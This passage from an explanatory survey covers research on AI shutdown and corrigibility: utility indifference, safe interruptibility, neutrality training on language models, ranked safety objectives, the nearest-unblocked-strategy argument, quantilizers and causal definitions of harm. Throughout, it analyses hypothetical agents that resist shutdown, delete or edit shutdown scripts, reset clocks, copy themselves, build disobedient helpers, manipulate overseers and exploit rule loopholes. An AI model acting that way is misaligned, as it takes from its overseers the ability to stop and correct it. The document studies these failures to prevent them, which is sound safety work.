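Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that uncertainty helps only if it covers the designers' mistake. For example, designers might tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it find out what produces it. The agent could be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The game also makes the human's choice the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first, learn more and then decide for itself.

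### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI system if it turned against humanity. A capable system could seize the detonator. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to the outcome, so that it has no reason to interfere, and this method does not depend on the system having doubts.

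A fixed reward for shutting down will not achieve this. If the repair is worth 10 to the agent, a shutdown reward of 4 gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown, and a reward of 15 gives it a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues warn that in the second case the agent might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press the button. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value the agent expects from continuing to run changes.

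The payment therefore has to vary. Let Uₙ be the utility of the normal task and Uₛ the utility of shutting down properly. The agent first takes an action a, then learns whether anyone has pressed the button. It receives Uₙ if nobody has, and Uₛ + f(a) if somebody has, where

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 1 from a proper shutdown, f is 9, which makes both worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability that the button is pressed. Once the button is pressed, f is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down properly.

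But the agent will not give up any value to keep its switch working either. Suppose it is writing a helper program. Making the helper obey shutdown commands takes extra work, which lowers the value of the task from 10 to 9.9. In a shutdown, Uₛ is 1 with an obedient helper and −100 with a disobedient one. The term f, which is added to Uₛ, is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 in the first case and 10 + 100 = 110 in the second. Because f offsets the damage a disobedient helper does, the agent gets 9.9 with the obedient helper and 10 with the disobedient one, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore builds the disobedient one. For the same reason, it would not spend a minute repairing a broken switch.

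Soares and colleagues also describe an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose an agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[Uₙ | no press] rises to 10, and the agent receives that amount even when the arm shuts it down. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit to destructive behaviour after bad news, so that people would press the button.

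Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of evaluating hypothetical outcomes might solve the coin problem. The missing incentive to preserve the switch looks harder to fix because it follows from the compensation itself. They note that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles. People could maintain the switch themselves, since the agent has no incentive to sabotage it, but this is more reasonable for a power switch outside the agent's control than for thousands of helper programs that the agent writes itself.

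### What interruptions teach a learning agent

An agent can also acquire a reason to avoid shutdown from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

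Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a second policy, such as "stop moving", and then returns to its learned policy. Whether this keeps interruptions from biasing what the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After an action that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, both move the old estimate towards a target:

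- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over all available actions.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each choice ends after one job. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its target uses the best available action even when the robot was forced to stop. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change, drawing a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the forced action.

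Their proof requires a finite environment in which the robot can reach every situation from every other and keeps trying every action. The probability of interruption can rise towards 1, but it must start lower, or the robot might never learn what happens when it is not interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, describes installing a kill switch as easy compared with training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

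It is unclear how far this carries over to modern systems. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, could easily be made safe in this way. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. But Orseau and Armstrong proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so high capability alone does not rule the property out.

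A second difficulty is that the agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If operators stop a robot at 2:00 every morning, it should put down its load at 1:55, but an agent that acts as if it won't be interrupted has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Making the time of shutdown irrelevant

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that can plan for a shutdown without trying to change when it happens. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. An agent counts as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

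For example, training might go wrong and produce an agent that cares only about making paperclips. People would want to switch it off. If it resisted, it would make one fewer paperclip now, but a late shutdown would become more likely. The table shows how many paperclips it would make in total.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
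| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both times, so it doesn't resist. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

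Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown will almost never resist shutdown, rather than tossing a coin over whether to resist. On this argument, a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so every real option gives some probability to each length of time. The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference among these lengths won't use resources to make one of them more likely. Thornley illustrates this with a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel. The assumption applies to resisting shutdown because doing so nearly always uses some time, energy or computation.

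Neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Suppose one option earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later. A stronger version of neutrality ignores how likely each shutdown time is and adds an option's utility if shutdown comes early to its utility if shutdown comes later. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who is sure that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment. Designers can also set the utility scales so that the agent plans as if an early shutdown were likely, which they cannot do with Armstrong's indifferent agents.

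The drawback is that neutrality can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 in either case if it is still running later. The chance of an early shutdown is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works, so the expected total is $3 for stealing and $100 for working. But stealing earns a dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then switch the agent off and retrain it to give theft a lower value. Designers would have to get neutrality right on the first attempt, but could correct everything else later.

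A neutral agent could still interfere with shutdown in some ways. It might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient, so Thornley recommends having several switches in different places. It might also create helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that producing a capable, non-neutral helper would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. The agent would not sacrifice anything to hide such a project. This argument about the agent's incentives is plausible, but it does not prove that the helpers would obey.

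### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. An agent repeats the same task many times without being able to remember its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In round 3, a perfect long run earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, and a perfect short run earns 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot remember what it did last, so it has to randomise. The maximum reward goes to agents that choose each length equally often and then collect as much as they can.

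Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using very simple agents that each learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They measured how randomly agents chose between two lengths, on a scale where 1 means an even choice. Agents trained with two common algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. On the new grids, the agents trained to choose randomly also collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice prevents an agent from fitting its training grids too closely.

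In July 2026, the team reported new results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A post about the revised paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes the tests. The team trained both models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each with a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. Training reduced the probability Qwen gave to the long options from 99.5 to 49 per cent, and afterwards both models almost always avoided the bad options.

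The more important test used 500 prompts of a kind the models had not trained on. Each prompt offered two answers, the first of which did not affect the time of shutdown. The second made a late shutdown more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score for each time of shutdown, as in the paperclip example. Training cut the average probability of the second answer from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. The share of prompts on which the second answer was the model's most likely one fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama.

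The models therefore learned something that carried over to a new kind of choice, but neutrality requires a zero probability of sacrificing anything to delay shutdown. A system that always gave its most likely answer would almost never make that sacrifice, but one that sampled its answers, as language models usually do, would make it in 23 to 30 per cent of cases. Llama also became reluctant to affect the time of shutdown when doing so required no sacrifice or was better for every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid the subject. In an earlier experiment, prompts offered a smaller model the chance to influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

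All these tests used single choices with the scores written out. An agent in real use would have to work out for itself, over a long task, what it would lose by resisting shutdown. Sceptics also suspect that making an agent reliably neutral is as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley answers that neutrality is a simple pattern, and that training can reward it accurately because anyone can observe how long an agent ran. The team plans to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other properties carry over to new situations.

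### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with a proof that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of zero ever after, or rewrite its reward to a high constant. Some disasters also earn a positive reward by mistake. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

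1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority objective cannot outweigh a higher one. For example, suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while waiting for approval has a weight of 100, so the agent scores +100 for waiting and −100 for acting without permission. Acting at once could raise the task score by at most 20, which is less than the 200 points the agent would lose by not waiting. Other conditions on the weights cover the remaining objectives.

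Nayebi's first objective penalizes the agent for bypassing the human, regardless of how much danger the agent estimates. A penalty for injuries, by contrast, has little effect when the agent thinks an injury is unlikely. Nayebi's objective also avoids the central problem of the off-switch game, because the agent waits for the human even when it is certain that it knows best.

In a one-round version of that game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Real agents would have to learn the five objectives from data and would make errors. The probability of a violation in one round is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. If C is 0.3 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 1.5 per cent. A further theorem extends the bound to longer tasks and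 to agents that create other agents, which utility indifference could not handle.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of ε. In the one-round theorem, the error in the learned objectives is the largest error over every possible course of events, which tests on sample cases cannot measure. For example, an agent might learn that the switch works whenever its indicator light is on, and then give a high score to a broken switch with a working light. Nayebi accepts that the problem becomes one of collecting good data and testing well, and regards this as progress because developers already know how to work on it. The game also has no penalty for waiting, but a company whose agents issue a million commands a day could not have a person approve each one.

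Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the conditions. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can answer in every case. If an agent runs some program and disables its switch when the program finishes, a procedure that could always predict the agent's behaviour could also solve the halting problem. Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps. Such a check can be useful, but it doesn't cover later steps.

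### Why this suits off switches better than people

Shutdown is much easier to define than injury. Engineers can specify the signal that triggers a shutdown and record when it arrives, so training can reward the right attitude to it. Agents with very different goals also have the same reason to resist shutdown, and one change to how they value it could remove that reason from all of them. But a robot arm might injure a worker because it is hurrying or taking a shortcut, or because its reward takes no account of people. Designers can change the scoring to remove the reason to hurry, but they have to find each such reason separately.

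An arm that is indifferent to being switched off is safer, but it shouldn't also be indifferent to hitting someone, because it would then take any shortcut that saves a second. Neutrality about shutdown could even remove a deterrent. If operators always stop an arm after it strikes a worker, an arm that maximises its total output has some reason to be careful. A neutral arm would disregard the increased chance of an early shutdown, just as Thornley's agent did when it stole.

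Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that a vigilant person switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping. That person might have an hour to decide about a bug fix, but a robot arm moving at one metre per second covers the last ten centimetres to a worker's hand in a tenth of a second. The arm therefore still needs a scanner that can stop it without waiting for a person.

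## The case that lists of forbidden actions fail

A company could give its software agent a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting the shutdown script or changing the machine's clock. Sceptics argue that no such list will keep a capable agent safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the main argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital. If the plan that best serves the agent's goal is harmful and the designers forbid it, the agent will turn to the next best plan, which is likely to resemble the first and be harmful for the same reason.

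### Maximising over what is left

Let A be the set of plans open to the agent, and let V(a) be the value of plan a by the agent's own goal. Without rules, the agent picks

a* = argmax V(a), over all a in A

which means the plan with the highest value. If the designers forbid a set of plans F, it picks

a′ = argmax V(a), over all a in A that are not in F

Arbital describes a penalty instead of a ban, but a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule has the same effect. Both leave the ranking of the remaining plans unchanged.

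Suppose the agent receives a shutdown notice partway through a repair, and a rule forbids it to delete or edit the shutdown script. The harm column gives a score for damage to the company, which is not part of the agent's goal.

| Plan | Value to the agent | Harm | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shutdown script | 9.0 | 100 | Yes |
| Edit the script so that it does nothing | 8.9 | 100 | Yes |
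| Set the machine's clock back | 8.8 | 100 | No |
| Finish the job from a copy on another machine | 8.0 | 300 | No |
| Save its notes and shut down | 1.0 | 0 | No |

With the rule in place, the agent sets the clock back instead of deleting the script, which leaves the agent 0.2 worse off and doesn't help the company. If the designers then forbid clock changes, the agent copies itself to another machine, which is worse. Forbidding copies as well would leave only the harmless plan, but a real agent has far more than five possible plans.

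Whether the next best plan is harmful depends on how value and harm are related, not just on the formula. In the table, the first four plans score well because they keep the agent running after people have tried to stop it, which is also why they are harmful. Any other plan that scores well above 1 will probably do the same.

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug not on the list, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to advertising it. In the last round, the system is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and it considers altering people's brains to produce opiates. The system can behave well for a while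 after each patch, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the patch has worked.

Even a rule with few gaps can fail against a policy that searches many plans. Suppose the rule blocks each harmful plan with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. A policy that considers one such plan has a 1 per cent chance of finding it unblocked. A policy that compares 100 of them, all better for its goal than any harmless plan, has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one unblocked. With 500 plans, the chance is over 99 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real gaps tend to cluster.

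### Eurisko's two fleets

The best-known historical case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat used it to design a fleet for the 1981 national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons.

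Many of the fleet's advantages came from loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes another case. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with moderately damaged front-line ships. The rules explicitly permitted the exchange, but players had used it only in desperation.

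The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow the exchange of ships and ban repairs, which removed most of the value of a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet keep its agility by having damaged ships sink themselves. Eurisko produced a new fleet under the new rules and won again.

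Lenat's own account says that he guided Eurisko's search. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed rules of thumb that seemed invalid and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 per cent. The new strategy also did not always resemble the old one. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the year before. The case is therefore good evidence that a search can find new exploits after a rule change, but weaker evidence that they will resemble the old ones. Designers who looked only for variations on the 1981 design would have missed the 1982 fleet.

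People also found ways round rules without a program. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes, complains that many players used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots, and suggests a more specific ban on robots. According to Arbital, when a profitable practice becomes illegal, businesses often move to a similar one that barely complies. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses language models to search for such loopholes in old versions of real regulations, then compares what they find with the amendments that regulators later made. One such loophole is to set up a share-trading plan just before an earnings announcement to lock in sales. The matching amendment forbids starting a plan while holding important information that is not yet public.

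Some software testers use the effect deliberately. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) trains agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. It withholds the reward for scoring strategies already found, so that agents look for a new one in the next round of training. According to the paper, exploits look so different from one another that they are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

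### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that the search is strong, the goal still favours the harm, many different plans are available, and the rule is incomplete. If any of these assumptions is false, part of the conclusion no longer follows.

A policy without a strong search may not find the harmful alternatives to a forbidden action. For example, an agent that has learned only one way to avoid shutdown might keep sending the blocked command until the machine turns off. This protection is limited, because a fault can shift to a similar action without any clever planning. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, the program might move its queen to the left edge for the same reason.

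If the agent's goal no longer gives it a reason to cause the harm, its next best plan need not be harmful. If the agent in the table earned 9.5 for saving its notes and shutting down, it would choose that plan with or without the rule. Utility indifference and neutrality about shutdown are both meant to change the agent's preferences in this way, so the sceptic's argument doesn't count against them.

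The size of the set of plans matters because designers can check a small set completely. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so if a program may not play in the centre, its designers can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. The corridor robot had three moves in each of six cells, and its shield could check them all. In such cases, the claim that designers will overlook something is false. But an agent with a command line can write and run new programs, so nobody can check its options one by one.

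Finally, a complete rule prevents the harm even when causing it would serve the agent's goal. A rule against all four harmful plans in the table would make the agent shut down, although shutting down scores 8 points less than the best of those plans. A power switch that software cannot control comes close to a complete rule for a single machine. Whether designers can write a complete rule for other harms depends on how well they can define those harms.

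Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted most of this in a reply to Yudkowsky, but thought that a system built to maximise something, with improvised penalties for bad solutions, was so clearly unworkable that reasonable people would look for other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich set of options, and he expected that they would.

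Today's agents fall somewhere between these views. A language model does not score every possible plan and pick the best, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and an agent that can retry after a rejected command also searches for alternatives during the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems exploiting their rewards and surroundings, concludes that ordinary constraints become less reliable as optimisers become more capable. It also argues that the common sense of large general-purpose models has not ended these exploits and often makes them more sophisticated. The collection cannot show how often such exploits happen, because people tend to record the striking cases.

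### Learning the rule from examples

Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, has suggested that a system could learn a general rule from a series of specific bans. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after the next ban a red one. A better robot would infer what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hopes that with enough varied examples, a system could infer restrictions very unlike any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. This looks more practical now that language models have usable concepts of damage and imprisonment.

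Yudkowsky answers that a simple word can have a complicated boundary. The set of molecules that count as "poisonous" has a very irregular shape, and a few labelled examples will not determine its whole boundary. In the earlier calculation, suppose that learning from examples raised the rule's coverage from 99 to 99.99 per cent. A policy that compared 100 harmful plans would then find a gap 1 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent, but a policy that compared 10,000 plans would still find one 63 per cent of the time. Learned patches therefore help most when the system's ability to search grows more slowly than the quality of its examples.

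A person also has to supply the examples, and Armstrong asks whether a system might learn to manipulate that person instead of learning the intended rule. If the robot gets a patch only when someone sees a broken vase, it can avoid further patches by sweeping the pieces under a rug.

### Listing what is permitted

Designers can also list the permitted actions and forbid everything else. Yudkowsky, a sceptic of forbidden lists, prefers this approach. Its advantage is that an oversight usually makes the agent less useful instead of more dangerous. For example, if nobody thought to permit clock changes, the agent cannot change the clock. Shields and restrictive permissions for software agents already work this way.

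A list of permitted acts is practical for a few fixed commands, but most useful tasks need general categories. *Conservative concept* illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that has to make a burrito safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things. The system should learn a simple category that includes the five burritos and as little else as possible, while still allowing a sixth. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow category would exclude burritos containing botulinum toxin because none of the examples contained any, even if nobody had thought to mention it.

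But a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* therefore argues that the category must cover the objects that caused the images, not the images themselves. The same problem arises with commands. Suppose the software agent is allowed to edit code and run the company's tests. It could write a "test" that resets the machine's clock and then run it, and both steps would be on the list of permitted actions. Running the tests under an account that cannot change the clock would prevent this, but the designers have to think of that restriction.

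Combinations of permitted acts are also hard to check. Twenty permitted commands can form 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten. Eurisko's exchange of damaged ships for tenders is a real example, since every part of it was legal. Designers can shorten the list or narrow each permission, but the agent can then do less of its job. *Conservative concept* accordingly presents conservatism as one component of a safe system.

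### Quantilizers

Another reply is to make the agent optimise less hard. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that does not always choose the highest-scoring action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and samples from that part. At q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that the human might take.

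Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Actions below the cut-off get Q(a) = 0. The actions that remain have a total base probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them sum to 1. An action on the cut-off may count only in part, which makes its probability smaller. For every action, then,

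Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q

The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution's expected cost is 0.001, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

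For example, suppose that human engineers who receive a shutdown notice interfere with it once in a thousand cases. An agent that imitates them does the same. If interference scores higher than anything else, all of it falls in the top 1 per cent of actions, so the quantilizer, which samples from that 1 per cent, interferes one time in ten. A maximiser would interfere every time. The designers did not have to list the ways to interfere, which is the method's main attraction for anyone who accepts the sceptic's argument. *When to use quantilization* also explains Taylor's result that no strategy achieves a higher expected utility than quantilization if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution.

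Sceptics can reply that a one-in-ten chance of attacking an off switch is far too high. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. After ten notices, the chance of at least one interference would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the bound weakens even faster. Each step's action can become 100 times as likely as it was for the human, so a harmful three-step plan could become a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

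The bound also requires that hidden costs are never negative. If ordinary actions have hidden benefits, these can cancel hidden losses in the average, so a low average cost no longer means that serious losses are rare. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, trained on human play, did better than reinforcement learning by the true measure on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the leaning task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theorem applied.

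A trustworthy base distribution is hard to obtain for work that people have never done. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, such as one trained on human text, but expresses doubt that quantilizing makes such models much more useful for alignment. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that an agent that accepts any result above a threshold might build a maximiser to achieve one, and describes quantilizers as possible incremental progress. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if that would be bizarre under the base distribution.

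Making a quantilizer more capable weakens the limit on how much harm it can do. If a human would think of a brilliant repair only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.000001 to choose it reliably. If the human's own actions have a 0.001 probability of causing harm, the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of harm is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

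## Can the forbidden action be defined?

A block can stop only actions that its designers have described. A well-known example of such a description is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The law is easy to understand but hard to program. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) repeats an objection that roboticists raised in 2009: the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

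### Turning the First Law into constraints

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was the first serious attempt to put Asimov's First Law into a form that a planning program could use. In two of its examples, an agent carries out its orders but causes harm through side effects. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

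Their main tool is a constraint called *dont-disturb*, which protects a condition C. If W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after the agent's j-th action, the constraint is

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ

For the software agent, C might be "this file is on the backup tape or still on the disk", applied to each file separately. Deleting a file that isn't on the tape would make C false, so the planner can add a step that copies the file to tape first. If that is impossible, it must leave out the deletion, even if a person ordered it. A weaker constraint, *restore*, has to hold only when the plan is finished, and direct orders override it. It is useful for tidying up, such as recompressing files that the agent had to open.

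Both constraints measure change from the starting state, so the agent doesn't have to repair damage that was already there when it started. Constraints of this kind can never contradict one another, because doing nothing satisfies them all. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant and that only the agent changes the world. Neither assumption holds in a factory. If a worker walks up to a stationary blade, the condition "nobody is within reach of the blade" becomes false, and the definition counts this as a violation even though the robot did nothing.

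They also considered the second half of Asimov's law, the duty to prevent harm. They expected users to find an agent with this duty extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Harmed compared with what?

A definition of harm has to compare the actual outcome with what would otherwise have happened, so that it counts only what the robot does to people. For example, a surgeon whose operation leaves a patient weaker has not harmed them if they would have died without it.

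Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. The harm that action a causes in circumstances x, when the outcome is y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so benefits to some people cannot cancel harm to others.

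Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated. Since the survival rates are the same, calculating the difference in harm requires a causal model of how the treatments work.

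A system can use the formula by maximising U − λh, where λ sets how much it avoids harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. When Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of drug doses, they found doses that were just as effective as those chosen by the standard method and much less harmful.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

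- The outcome is worse for that person than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) rescore the two treatments in *Quantifying Harm*, taking a cure as the default. On their account, Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills because it causes their deaths, even if the disease would have killed them anyway. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 per cent dead. If the treatments' effects are independent, 80 per cent of those people would have survived Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of patients. Both definitions favour Treatment 1, but only this one counts it as harming anyone.

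Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default of "no treatment", a doctor who treats nobody never counts as causing harm. Likewise, a robot whose default is to stand still never counts as causing harm by standing still.

### Omissions, doomed victims and small risks

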